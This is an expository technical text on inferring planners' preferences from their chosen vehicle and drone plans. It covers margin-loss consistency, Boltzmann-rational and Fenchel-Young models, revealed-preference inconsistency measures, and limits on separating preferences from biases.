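A loss is Fisher consistent if minimising its expected value leads to the best prediction, given unlimited data and no restrictions on how plans are scored. With a unit margin, the best prediction is the most common plan. With more than two possible plans, the hinge loss is guaranteed to find the most common plan only if that plan's probability is at least one half. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) attributes this result to *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007).

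Suppose each plan's score can be set freely and the most common plan, chosen with probability p, leads all the others by t, where t is between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 − t when the planner submits that plan and 1 + t otherwise, so the average loss is 1 + (1 − 2p)t. The lead therefore reduces the average loss only if p is above one half. If a planner chooses A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, giving all three the same score produces a lower average loss than favouring A.

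When scores come from feature weights instead of being set freely, even a plan with a majority of the submissions may not score above the others. In the five-plan example, the best fit is all-zero weights when 55% of the submissions are A and 45% are D.

*A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014) tested this problem with three to ten classes. The most common class had a probability of 0.46, and the others shared the remainder equally. The hinge loss made more errors as the number of classes grew, while a logarithmic loss stayed at a 54% error rate, the lowest possible with these probabilities. The problem could be worse in real fleets, because many nearly identical assignments may share the probability, leaving none close to a majority.

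Changing the margin function helps only in some cases. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that consistency requires the margin to be a distance for which, given any three plans, some point lies between every two of them. They also prove that distances along a line or a branching tree, which meet this condition, give consistency. The number of tasks that two plans assign to different vehicles does not meet the condition if there are at least three vehicles to choose from. Neither does the corresponding count for one-to-one assignments of vehicles to tasks. Any distance gives consistency if one plan has a probability of at least one half.

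The margin function also defines which prediction counts as best. Suppose plans A, B and C lie one unit apart on a line from fast to safe, and planners choose A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Predicting B gives the smallest expected distance from the chosen plan, even though planners choose it least often.

One repair, from Nowak-Vila and colleagues, restricts the set over which the hinge loss takes its maximum. This restores consistency for the unit margin but not for every margin function. A max-min version is always consistent but more complicated. Adding up the shortfalls against all rivals, instead of taking the largest, does not solve the problem. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves this using three classes with probabilities just below 1/2, exactly 1/3 and just above 1/6.

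Liu proposes bounding the scores or capping the loss. In the example with nine A's and one D, capping each plan's loss at 2 makes every w above 2/3 fit equally well, as if D were absent. However, the capped loss is no longer convex.

These failures arise when the same instance can lead to different choices. Long and Servedio (2013) prove in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* that the unit-margin hinge loss works if some weights predict every choice correctly and can be scaled up freely. With large enough weights, the correct choice wins by the full margin in nearly every case, so the loss approaches zero.

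They also generated error-free data with ten classes and 100 input variables and compared the hinge loss with a Fisher-consistent logistic loss. Training with the hinge loss classified 94.4% of new cases correctly, compared with 87.5% for the logistic loss. Fisher consistency assumes unrestricted scores, but both methods were limited to linear ones. The hinge loss only required the right class to score higher than the others, while the logistic loss also penalised high scores for similar classes. An operator who almost always finds the best plan is closer to this error-free case than to the planner who chooses A only 40% of the time.

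## Boltzmann-rational models: better plans are more likely

A margin fit ranks plans but doesn't estimate how often a planner will choose each one. A Boltzmann-rational model does, by giving every feasible plan a probability that falls exponentially with its cost:

P(plan) = exp(−β × cost of the plan) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all feasible plans, so the probabilities add up to 1. β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the planner picks lower-cost plans. All feasible plans are equally likely at β = 0, and the probability of the best plan approaches 1 as β grows.

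For the five-plan instance with w = 0.8 and β = 2, the model gives:

| Plan | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 81% |
| B | 4.0 | 16% |
| D | 5.0 | 2% |
| C | 6.8 | 0.06% |
| E | 9.0 | 0.0007% |

The odds between two plans depend only on the difference in their costs. B's cost is 0.8 higher than A's, so A is exp(2 × 0.8) times as likely as B, or about five times.

### Origins in economics and robotics

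McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the rule to the psychologist Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. It follows that each option has a positive score and that people choose it with probability proportional to its score. The Boltzmann model uses exp(−β × cost) as the score. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, turned the idea into a statistical method in which the scores depend on measured attributes of the options.

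The same probabilities arise if a planner misjudges each plan's cost by a separate random amount, then always picks the plan that seems to have the lowest cost. The errors must follow an extreme-value distribution, a skewed bell curve, with a spread proportional to 1/β. Because this error is in each plan's cost (objective-space error) and not in the weights, the model can produce D.

McFadden tested the method on BART, then a new railway in the Bay Area. In an article for Access Magazine, McFadden recalls forecasting that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, when the official forecast was about 15%. The share after the line opened was 6.2%. But an accurate total can hide errors in the individual weights, and McFadden adds that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since the model overestimated how far people would walk to a station.

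Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the same formula in a different way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards behind a sequence of actions. Ziebart and colleagues wanted a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of the demonstrated routes. Many distributions can match these averages, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out.

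To find it, write p for the probability of a plan and maximise −Σ p log p, subject to the matching averages and to the probabilities summing to 1. With one multiplier θ for each feature, setting the slope to zero gives

log p = constant − θ·(features of the plan),

which is the Boltzmann rule. The multipliers are the feature weights times β.

### Likelihood, gradient and feature matching

Fitting the model means finding the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. If φ(y) denotes the features of a demonstration y, its log-likelihood is

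log P(y) = −θ·φ(y) − log Z(θ).

The slope of log Z with respect to θ is minus the average of the features, weighted by the model's probabilities. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

expected features under the model − features of the demonstration,

summed over all demonstrations. The updates work like the solver-based ones for the suboptimality gap, with the model's average in place of a single best plan. The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so this search has no false peaks.

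At the best fit the gradient is zero, so the model's expected features equal their averages in the demonstrated plans. A planner with w = 0.8 and β = 2 produces plans with an average time of 2.40 and an average risk of 7.27. No other combination of w and β gives those two averages, so with enough of this planner's plans, the fit recovers w and β.

Feature matching also guarantees that, if the true cost is some weighted sum of the features, plans drawn from the fitted model have the same average true cost as the demonstrations, even if the fitted weights are wrong. The model reproduces the human planner's mistakes along with the good choices. The guarantee applies to plans drawn at random from the model, whereas an automated planner would normally propose the lowest-cost plan under the fitted weights.

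Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Using 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns, they fitted one set of weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. The gains are modest, but the drivers' trade-offs were unknown and a single set of weights was unlikely to explain every trip.

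### Nine As and one D under the Boltzmann model

Fitting the model to the ten plans from earlier, nine As and one D, gives w = 1 and β = 1.1, though the true w is 0.8. D's cost is 1 higher than B's at every w, so under the model B is always exp(β) times as likely as D. The sample doesn't fit that pattern because it has one D and no Bs. Raising w makes B less likely relative to A, and lowering β makes D more likely.

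At these values, the expected time is 2.3, which matches the data, but the expected risk is 7.5, compared with 7.7 in the data. Matching both would require a negative weight on risk, which the fit does not allow.

Analysts often fix β in advance and fit only the weights. The answer then depends on the chosen β:

| Fixed β | Fitted w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
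| very large | 0.67 |

A high β means that the planner rarely overlooks a lower-cost plan, so fitting accounts for D by moving w towards the tie between A and B, where D's cost is closest to that of the best plan. If β is low, carelessness can explain D instead.

### Separating beta from the weights

Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with β = 2 give the same probabilities as weights of 1.6 and 0.4 with β = 1, because the formula uses only the product of β and each weight. Rodríguez notes in *The Conditional Logit Model* that, equivalently, choice models in general cannot separate the variance of the error from the coefficients. Making the weights sum to 1 removes this ambiguity, and β is then the sum of the unnormalised weights. Without this step, a careful planner and a careless one with identical priorities would appear to have different weights.

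Error-free data have no best β. If all ten plans are A, then for any w above 2/3, increasing β always brings the probability of A closer to 1. The same problem can occur when the data contain errors. With nine As and one B, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows and w approaches 2/3. Under such a fit, the planner is very precise, and B appears because the two plans are almost tied.

A prior on the weights keeps β finite. Suppose the prior density falls as exp(−θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unnormalised weights on time and risk. The most probable β is then 1.6 after ten observations of A and 2.7 after a hundred. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that such a penalty amounts to matching the average features only approximately, with more leeway for features whose averages are more uncertain.

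The prior alone does not produce a sensible w. In both cases the most probable w is 1, because that gives A its largest lead over B. The posterior mean is less extreme. If β is known to be 2 and every w is equally plausible beforehand, the mean after ten As is 0.92.

### The link to the suboptimality gap

Dividing the negative log-likelihood by β gives

−log P(y)/β = cost of y + (log Z)/β.

Z is at least exp(−β × best cost), because it includes the best plan, and at most N times that, where N is the number of feasible plans. The expression therefore lies between the suboptimality gap of y and the gap plus (log N)/β. As β grows, (log N)/β goes to zero and the two losses become the same. At w = 0.8, D has a gap of 1.8, and the expression is 1.90 at β = 2 and 1.80 at β = 10. This is why the last row of the table above gives the same answer as the suboptimality fit.

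With real fleets, β may have to be much larger before the two losses agree. If each of ten tasks can go to any of five vehicles, there are about 9.8 million possible plans, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 16. At β = 2, the losses could then differ by as much as 16/2 = 8 units of cost.

### When errors don't follow costs

Like the Fechner model, the Boltzmann model assumes that errors are rarer when they lose more utility, so it doesn't suit slips such as clicking on the wrong row of a list. Suppose the planner chooses A nine times and the one slip is E instead of D. At w = 0.8 and β = 2, the model predicts E about once in 130,000 plans. Fitting the model to these ten plans lowers β to 0.71 and again gives w = 1. The fitted model predicts A only 73% of the time, although the planner chose it 90% of the time.

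A single β also implies that people plan large missions more reliably than small ones. If every time and risk in the five-plan instance doubled, the probability of A would rise from 81% to 96%. Dividing the costs in each instance by a measure of the instance's size, much as a relative gap does, would avoid this.

Nor does the model account for hidden rules, such as the cap on risk, or for other biases, which need models of their own.

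### Too many plans to add up

The gradient requires the expected features, and computing them exactly means summing over every feasible plan. The structure of some problems makes this sum easier to compute. If each task can go to any vehicle and its cost doesn't depend on the other assignments, Z is a product of one small sum per task. For routes, Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated costs of the roads that leave each junction, and then forwards to find how often the model uses each road. In their taxi test, they also saved time by considering only reasonably good routes.

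Most vehicle assignments don't separate so neatly. Sending twenty drones to twenty regions, one to each, allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ plans. If a plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its drone-region pairs, a standard algorithm quickly finds the lowest-cost plan, but no known fast algorithm computes Z exactly.

One way to avoid the sum is to model the planner as choosing one step at a time, comparing only the options for that step, but this changes the model's predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A step-by-step model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas a model over whole routes gives each a third. A dispatcher who fixes assignments one at a time may well behave like the step-by-step model, but someone who compares complete plans would not.

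Sampling replaces the full sum with a sum over some of the plans. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) treat a demonstration as a choice from a set containing it and the trajectories the learning agent has produced so far. The agent then retrains on the new reward estimate and adds new trajectories to the set. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) have a robot infer the intent behind one to three demonstrations. They write the normalising sum for a given strategy as an average over motions that a planning program proposes. They consider the full likelihood intractable, because scoring each candidate intent would mean solving many hard planning problems, so they use a faster approximate score.

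The estimate depends on which rival plans are sampled. Suppose the sample for the five-plan instance contains A, C, D and E but misses B. A then has the lowest cost in the sample for every w above 1/2, so a planner who submits A could seem to have a w of 0.55. Random samples from a large problem mostly contain bad plans like E, which help little in estimating the weights. Using a solver to generate good rivals helps, but the estimate is biased unless the calculation corrects for how often the solver produces each one.

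Perturbation methods draw plans by adding random noise to the costs and calling the solver. Giving every plan its own extreme-value noise would produce exact Boltzmann samples but require 2.4 × 10¹⁸ random numbers, one per plan. In practice, these methods add noise to the cost of each drone-region pair, which takes only 400 random numbers. The average features of the resulting plans then replace the expected features in the gradient.

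Two plans that share most of their assignments also share most of their noise, so their errors are correlated and this is no longer the Boltzmann model. The method still has a convex loss and works with any solver that handles the forward problem. Most of the computation comes from the number of solver calls, since twenty draws per instance require solving twenty forward problems for that instance at each step.

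### Duplicate plans

Suppose B can be carried out in five ways that differ only in which of several identical vehicles does each task. If the list of feasible plans includes all five, the model counts each as a separate option. At w = 0.8 and β = 2, the probability of A then falls from 81% to 49%, and the total probability of B rises from 16% to 50%, although the planner faces the same trade-off as before.

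The duplicates also distort the fitted weights. Suppose we have many plans from a planner who chooses A 81% of the time and some version of B 16% of the time. With five Bs in the list and β fixed at 2, the fitted w is 0.93 instead of 0.80. If the fit also estimates β, w rises to 1. This happens because the duplicates make the model predict far more Bs than the data contain, and the fit accounts for the difference with a strong preference for speed.

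Economists have known about this problem since at least 1960, when, according to McFadden, Debreu pointed out that Luce's rule gives similar options too much combined probability. McFadden illustrates the point with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Someone who prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other, so adding the second bicycle should mainly take choices away from the first. Rodríguez describes the equivalent case of a train, a red bus and a blue bus. If half of the travellers take the train and a quarter take each bus, removing the blue bus should leave an even split between train and bus, but the model predicts two train travellers for every bus traveller.

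*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect on people. In a control task, participants chose between two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. This group had only 37 people, so the true share is uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way, but the prediction was still clearly too low.

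The simplest correction is to list each distinct plan once. If some vehicles are identical, a planner can number them and add a constraint that allows only one ordering. Bobu and colleagues derive another option, a two-stage choice, from an economic model called the attribute rule. The planner first chooses a set of features by the Boltzmann rule and then picks at random among the plans that have those features. The probability of A returns to 81%, and each version of B gets about 3%.

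Exact merging doesn't help with near-duplicates, such as five versions of B that differ by a few seconds. Bobu and colleagues' LESS model handles these by dividing each plan's exponentiated score by the density of similar plans around it. Similarity falls with the squared distance between features, at a rate set by the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 1 in the five-plan example, the probability of A is 83% with five identical Bs and 86% with one. The correction almost removes the effect of the copies, but it also changes the original 81% because it treats B and D as partly similar.

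LESS gave mixed results for inference. In simulations, it found the true reward more often than the Boltzmann model when the demonstrations came from LESS, and less often when they came from the Boltzmann model. In another test, people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers repeated each inference with ten random samples of alternative paths. For the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more stable answers than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100 paths, but not with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers combined all twelve participants' demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more stable.

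McFadden discusses a different remedy, in which people's weights vary and each option also has a small independent error. All five Bs have the same cost under any weights, so a change in weights makes them all better or worse together, and the copies mainly take probability from one another. In 1976 the probabilities were too hard to compute for more than about four options. Simulation now makes larger problems practical, although each draw of the weights still requires solving the forward problem.

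### The Fenchel-Young loss

The Boltzmann likelihood is the suboptimality loss of a slightly different forward problem. Li and colleagues use this connection, which comes from work on classification and ranking, to build a loss for inverse optimization. They add a term λΩ(x) to the forward problem, where Ω is a curved function of the plan x and λ is a positive number. This regularised problem has a single solution that changes smoothly with the weights. Its suboptimality gap is the Fenchel-Young loss:

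loss = [cost of y + λΩ(y)] − minimum over x of [cost of x + λΩ(x)].

Let x be a list of shares, one for each plan, and let Ω be the negative entropy, Σ x log x. With λ = 1/β, the minimizing shares are the Boltzmann probabilities and the minimum is −(log Z)/β. A demonstration gives one plan a share of 1, so its Ω is zero and the loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by β.

If the quadratic term Ω(x) = ½‖x‖² is used instead, the best shares in the five-plan instance at w = 0.8 and λ = 1 are 90% for A, 10% for B and exactly zero for the rest. Submitting D still gives a finite loss of 1.81, whereas a probability model that gave D zero probability would have an infinite loss.

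For nine As and one D, the quadratic version with λ = 1 gives the true value, w = 0.8, but only by luck. The fitted w is (4 + 0.8λ)/6 for small and moderate λ, so λ = 0.1 gives 0.68 and λ = 2 gives 0.93.

Like the plain suboptimality loss, this loss is convex when costs are linear in the weights, and its gradient is the difference in features between the demonstration and a solution, here the regularised one. Each gradient step therefore requires only the regularised solution, not a sum over all plans.

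For whole-number plans, the solver has to allow mixtures. If every entry of x must be zero or one, each entry equals its own square, so the quadratic term only adds λ/2 for each task-vehicle pair in use and does no smoothing. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm avoids this by building a mixture of complete plans. It repeatedly uses an ordinary solver to find the lowest-cost plan under the current slopes of the regularised cost, then adds that plan to the mixture. This takes several solver calls per instance at each fitting step, but it doesn't require a list of plans or the dual.

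### Guarantees and their conditions

Li and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between the predicted and true plans is at most

2 × (regularisation error) + (4/λ) × (excess loss).

The regularisation error is the average squared distance between the regularised and ordinary solutions under the fitted weights. The excess loss is the fit's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. A smaller λ reduces the first term but amplifies the second, so λ should shrink as the amount of data grows, but not too fast.

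The proof assumes that each record is the best plan plus zero-mean noise, but noise cannot have zero mean if it comes from mistakenly choosing another feasible plan. To bound the error for a given number of records, Li and colleagues also assume that the costs are bounded away from zero and that, in each instance, some admissible weights make the regularised solution equal the average record. They acknowledge that the last assumption could be strong. They derive the full bound only for ball-shaped feasible sets, and sets of feasible vehicle assignments do not have this shape.

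### Accuracy and speed

In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the forward problem consists of ten decisions, each either −1 or 1 and each with its own unknown cost. The table gives the average squared distance between predicted and true decisions after fitting 1,000 records. Each wrong decision adds 4 to the squared distance, so a value of 0.50 means about one wrong decision in 80. The times are for 100 runs with noisy records.

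| Fit | Noisy records | Noisy costs | No noise | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young, quadratic | 0.50 | 3.39 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Semiparametric | 1.39 | 4.20 | 1.40 | 3,206 |
| Variational inequality | 3.54 | 4.04 | 0.00 | 54 |
| KKT residual | 9.95 | 9.86 | 0.04 | 63 |

The Fenchel-Young fit has a large advantage when the noise is in the records. When the noise is in the costs, its advantage is smaller, and more data hardly help because the error is already down to 3.70 with 50 records. Without noise, smoothing slightly increases the error. In a second simulation, where the planner divides a limited total among ten options, the Fenchel-Young fit had an error of 0.53 with 1,000 noise-free records, while the variational-inequality and KKT fits had zero error.

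Some of the advantage with noisy records may come from the penalty rather than the smoothing. The variational-inequality fit, as Li and colleagues write it, squares the slacks, while the Fenchel-Young loss keeps the signs of the errors, so they can cancel.

The speed advantage also depends on the problem. In the simulation with ten separate decisions, a simple formula gives the regularised solution. In the simulation with a limited total, each step needs a solver, and 100 runs with 1,000 noisy records took 97 seconds, compared with 79 for the variational inequality and 50 for the KKT fit. Vehicle assignment would also need a solver.

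Making λ positive mattered more than its exact value. In several simulations, errors dropped sharply once λ was above zero, and in the one with ten separate decisions they stayed about the same up to roughly 0.5. Larger values made the predictions worse. When there are enough data, Li and colleagues suggest choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on records left out of the fit.

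They also predicted routes across downtown Los Angeles, using two years of travel times on 93 links between districts, along with weather and calendar data. On average, routes from the Fenchel-Young fit took 0.84% longer than the fastest ones. The figure was 3.26% for a margin method for linear programs, 12.4% for the KKT fit, and around 30% for the semiparametric and variational-inequality fits. The Fenchel-Young fit took 11 seconds, and the others took between 4 and 20 minutes. However, the routes in the data were shortest paths they had computed from the recorded travel times, so the test didn't include drivers' mistakes or preferences.

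## Telling random error from systematic deviation

Suppose an operator sees the five-plan instance twice and submits A one day and B the next. These choices are inconsistent, because no strict ranking of the plans can put A above B and B above A. Another operator submits D every time, although B is available. These choices are consistent, but D's cost is 1 higher than B's at every w, so no weights on time and risk can explain them. The model is misspecified because it lacks something, perhaps a feature or a rule, that would account for D.

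The size of the loss does not distinguish these problems. If an operator submits A five times and C five times, the plans' average time and risk equal D's, so the suboptimality loss is the same as for ten Ds at every w, with a minimum of 1. More plans from the operator who alternates would show how often each choice occurs, but more Ds would add no information.

### How economists measure inconsistency

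Economists face a similar problem when they infer tastes from purchases. They start from revealed preference, the principle that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable must like the purchased bundle at least as much. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought it and something extra. Purchases are inconsistent if these comparisons form a cycle.

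Suppose a fleet manager has 12 a day to spend on fuel and batteries. On Monday a drum of fuel costs 1 and a battery costs 2, and the manager buys 2 drums and 5 batteries. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the manager buys 5 drums and 2 batteries. Each bundle would have cost 9 on the day the manager bought the other one, so each is revealed to be strictly better than the other.

Three indices measure how serious such cycles are:

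- The Houtman-Maks index counts the fewest purchases that an analyst must discard to break every cycle. Here it is one of the two.
- The Varian index shrinks the budget for each purchase separately, by as little as possible, until the cycles disappear. Cutting Monday's budget by just over 25% puts Tuesday's bundle out of reach, and Tuesday's budget can stay at 12. The average cut is about 12.5%.
- The Afriat index shrinks every budget by the same percentage, which here is 25%.

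Afriat proved in 1967 that if purchases contain no cycles, some utility function explains all of them. That function can require two numbers for every purchase, which makes it hard to interpret. Analysts usually fit a formula with a few parameters instead, but a simple formula may fail to explain even perfectly consistent choices.

### Splitting the misfit in two

Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, connect these indices to how well a utility function fits a shopper's choices. For each candidate function, they calculate the least money that would have bought a bundle as good as the chosen one. Anything the shopper spent beyond that amount is waste under that function, much like a suboptimality gap under a set of weights.

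They prove that the Varian index equals the lowest waste that any well-behaved utility function can achieve on the data. A restricted family of functions can do no better, so its misfit has two parts:

misfit of the model = inconsistency + misspecification.

Inconsistency is the waste that remains under the best well-behaved function, and misspecification is the extra waste from using a particular formula. The same split works for the Houtman-Maks index if misfit is measured as the number of unexplained purchases, and for the Afriat index if it is measured as the waste in the worst purchase. Inconsistency depends only on the data, so parameters that minimise the sum of the two also minimise misspecification.

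Halevy and colleagues illustrate the split with two participants from an earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which each person divided money between two risky assets 50 times. One participant's choices contained no cycles, yet the best-fitting version of the model implied an average waste of 13.2%. The model described the other participant better, despite 114 violations of consistency. That person's total waste was only 5.6%, of which 2.9 percentage points were inconsistency.

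### An experiment with 203 people

The Varian-based fit measures misfit in value. The usual alternative in this field resembles the distance loss: it picks the parameters whose predicted choices lie closest to the observed ones. To compare the two, Halevy and colleagues recruited 203 people, mostly students, at the University of British Columbia. Each participant first divided tokens between two accounts in 22 problems with different exchange rates, knowing that a coin flip would decide which account paid out. Software immediately fitted the same two-parameter model by both methods. It then built nine pairs for that participant, each a safe payment and a gamble, for which the two fits predicted opposite choices.

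The value-based fit predicted 986 of the 1,827 choices, or 54%. The fits disagreed on every pair, so the distance-based fit predicted the other 46%. Because the pairs exclude all the easy cases on which both fits agreed, 54% does not measure overall accuracy. For 103 participants, one fit predicted at least seven of the nine choices (the value-based fit for 61 and the distance-based fit for 42).

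Most of the advantage came from participants with non-convex preferences, who favour extreme options over balanced ones. The value-based fit predicted 62.5% of choices for the 29 people whose preferences were non-convex under both methods, and 52.3% for the 150 whose preferences were convex under both. The advantage in the convex group was no longer significant after Halevy and colleagues removed very inconsistent participants and poorly separated pairs.

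A person with non-convex preferences never picks certain options from a straight budget line, so the 22 problems left part of that person's preferences unobserved. Quite different parameters could then fit equally well, and the distance-based fit usually produced the more extreme ones. Weighted sums have a similar limitation, because some plans, such as the earlier one with time 7 and risk 3, never have the lowest weighted sum in the full list. Offering plans in pairs can expose this limitation, because an operator who chooses that plan over both B and C is consistent, but no value of w fits both choices.

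Misspecification was also the larger part of the misfit. Among the 200 participants whose inconsistency Halevy and colleagues could compute well, it made up more than 90% of the total for about three quarters, and at least half for everyone. They also restricted the model to expected utility, which drops one parameter. This increased misspecification by less than 10% for 80 of the 196 participants in that comparison. An analyst could use the same kind of comparison to test whether weights on time and risk are enough to describe an operator's plans, or whether a weight on fuel is also needed.

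### From budgets to vehicle plans

The money-based measure does not carry over to vehicle plans, because they have no prices and a list of feasible plans cannot be shrunk by 25%. Counting unexplained choices works for any menu. A submitted plan is revealed to be better than every other feasible plan for that instance. The analyst first counts the submissions that no single strict ranking can explain, then the additional ones that no w can explain. Ties must be excluded because a ranking that rates all plans equally would explain every submission, as all-zero weights do.

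| Ten submissions | Lowest suboptimality loss | Unexplained by any ranking | Additional, unexplained by any w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine As, one D | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five As, five Cs | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Ten Ds | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten Bs, because of a hidden cap on risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts distinguish the operator who alternates from the one who always submits D. They don't reveal any problem with the ten Bs, even though the planner's true w is 0.8.

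The split depends on which rankings the analyst allows. If less time and less risk must always be better, no permitted ranking explains D, and all ten Ds move from the last column to the one before it. But if D saves fuel, it would be a mistake to call that operator inconsistent. The analyst should therefore not assume that the features are complete when defining the broad set of rankings.

A count of zero contradictions can also mean that the choices had no chance to conflict. Halevy and colleagues picked budget lines that overlap because otherwise few purchases could contradict one another. Real missions differ in their tasks and vehicles, so operators may never choose between the same two plans twice. An archive of a thousand missions could look perfectly consistent even if the operators had planned at random.

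With a large fleet, it is also hard to find the largest set of submissions that one set of weights explains. For linear programs, one way to search for it is to set the distance threshold in Shahmoradi and Lee's quantile method to zero and raise the required share of submissions until no weights qualify.

### Checks on a fitted model

The simplest check is to give an operator the same instance again, with the map mirrored and the vehicles renamed so that the operator doesn't just repeat a remembered answer. Variation between the repeats cannot come from a feature or rule that stayed the same. This variation also limits the model's accuracy. If an operator submits plan A on nine out of ten repeats, no fixed prediction for that instance can be right more than 90% of the time, so a model that reaches 90% has no systematic deviation left to explain there.

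An analyst can also check whether the suboptimality gap varies across missions with something the model leaves out, such as fuel use, weather or time of day. If the gaps grow with fuel use, fuel use is a natural candidate for a new feature.

But the gaps can appear in the wrong instances, because the fit has already adjusted to the error. Suppose the planner with w = 0.8 and a hidden cap of 6 on risk also handles an instance with two plans, H with time 2 and risk 5, and J with time 3 and risk 2. The cap has no effect here, and the planner correctly submits H, which requires w ≥ 3/4. In the five-plan instance, the cap rules out A and the planner submits B, which requires w ≤ 2/3. If the data contain equal numbers of both instances, the suboptimality fit gives w = 2/3. At that weight, B has no gap and H has a gap of 1/3, so the only apparent error is in the instance where the planner followed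 the model exactly.

Fitting groups of missions separately avoids this problem. If the analyst splits the missions by whether a high-risk plan was available, one group gives w ≥ 3/4 and the other gives w ≤ 2/3. Random errors would not usually produce non-overlapping ranges for the two types of mission.

An additional weight can only improve the fit to the data used for fitting, so held-out instances are needed to test whether a new feature captures a real pattern. A random tenth of the missions would contain the same cap on risk as the rest, so a wrong model could still predict them well. Holding out a whole type of mission is a more demanding test, as is designing new choices for which two candidate models predict different outcomes, as Halevy and colleagues did.

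In 2019, Chan, Lee and Terekhov proposed a measure of fit for linear programs, modelled on R² in regression. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the fit's error to the average error under a set of reference cost vectors, one for each constraint. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means a fit no better than the average reference.

For the five plans, the reference can be the average suboptimality loss over all w from 0 to 1. For nine As and one D, that average is 1.67 and the fitted loss is 0.1, so the measure is 0.94. The measure is 0.4 both for ten Ds and for five As and five Cs. It is 1 for the planner with the hidden cap, who submits B ten times. A low value therefore indicates a problem but not which one, and a high value does not guarantee that the weights are right.

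### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

These checks can show that a model is wrong, but they can't always tell a preference from a bias. For example, the planner described earlier who forgets about risk makes the same choices in every instance as a careful planner with w = 1, so observing more missions can't tell us which planner we have.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) turn this difficulty into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume an observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so the difficulty does not come from limited data. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward, which describes what the person wants, and a planning method, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases.

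If behaviour is the only evidence, any reward is possible, because some planning method ignores the reward and produces the observed actions anyway. If an assistant has to act knowing nothing about the reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, so they add that as a second premise and measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planning method. At least three absurd explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

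- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

A program for any of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter. Reversing both the reward and the planning method leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether someone is seeking a thing or avoiding it.

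The last premise is that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A reasonable account must state how strong each bias is in each situation, and people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person over time. The argument also assumes an ordinary programming language, since one could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol.

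Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and which ways of planning are reasonable, because behaviour alone can't supply them. Inverse optimization already makes some of these assumptions. Requiring non-negative weights on time and risk rules out a person who is trying to waste time, and assuming that people choose good plans rules out the fixed script. Neither assumption helps with the planner who always forgets about risk.

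Some researchers add more specific assumptions. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann review, infer preferences together with particular biases, such as heavily favouring immediate rewards. This works only if the candidate biases include the right one. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planning method from data, in a separate step from learning the reward, but ran into considerable practical difficulties. A similar approach for vehicle plans would be to give operators practice missions with stated weights, see how their plans differ from the best ones, and assume that the same habits carry over to real missions.

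Others reject the premise that observed behaviour is the only evidence. An analyst can ask operators why they submitted a plan, or have them compare two finished plans. If an operator says "I never looked at the risk display", the analyst can distinguish a forgetful planner from a careful one. But answers contain errors too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, so treating the answers as reliable is another assumption, though perhaps a mild one.

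### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much harm a wrong model of behaviour does when people choose actions step by step. They assume unlimited data and a separate reward for every possible step, and ask when the learned reward still leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward.

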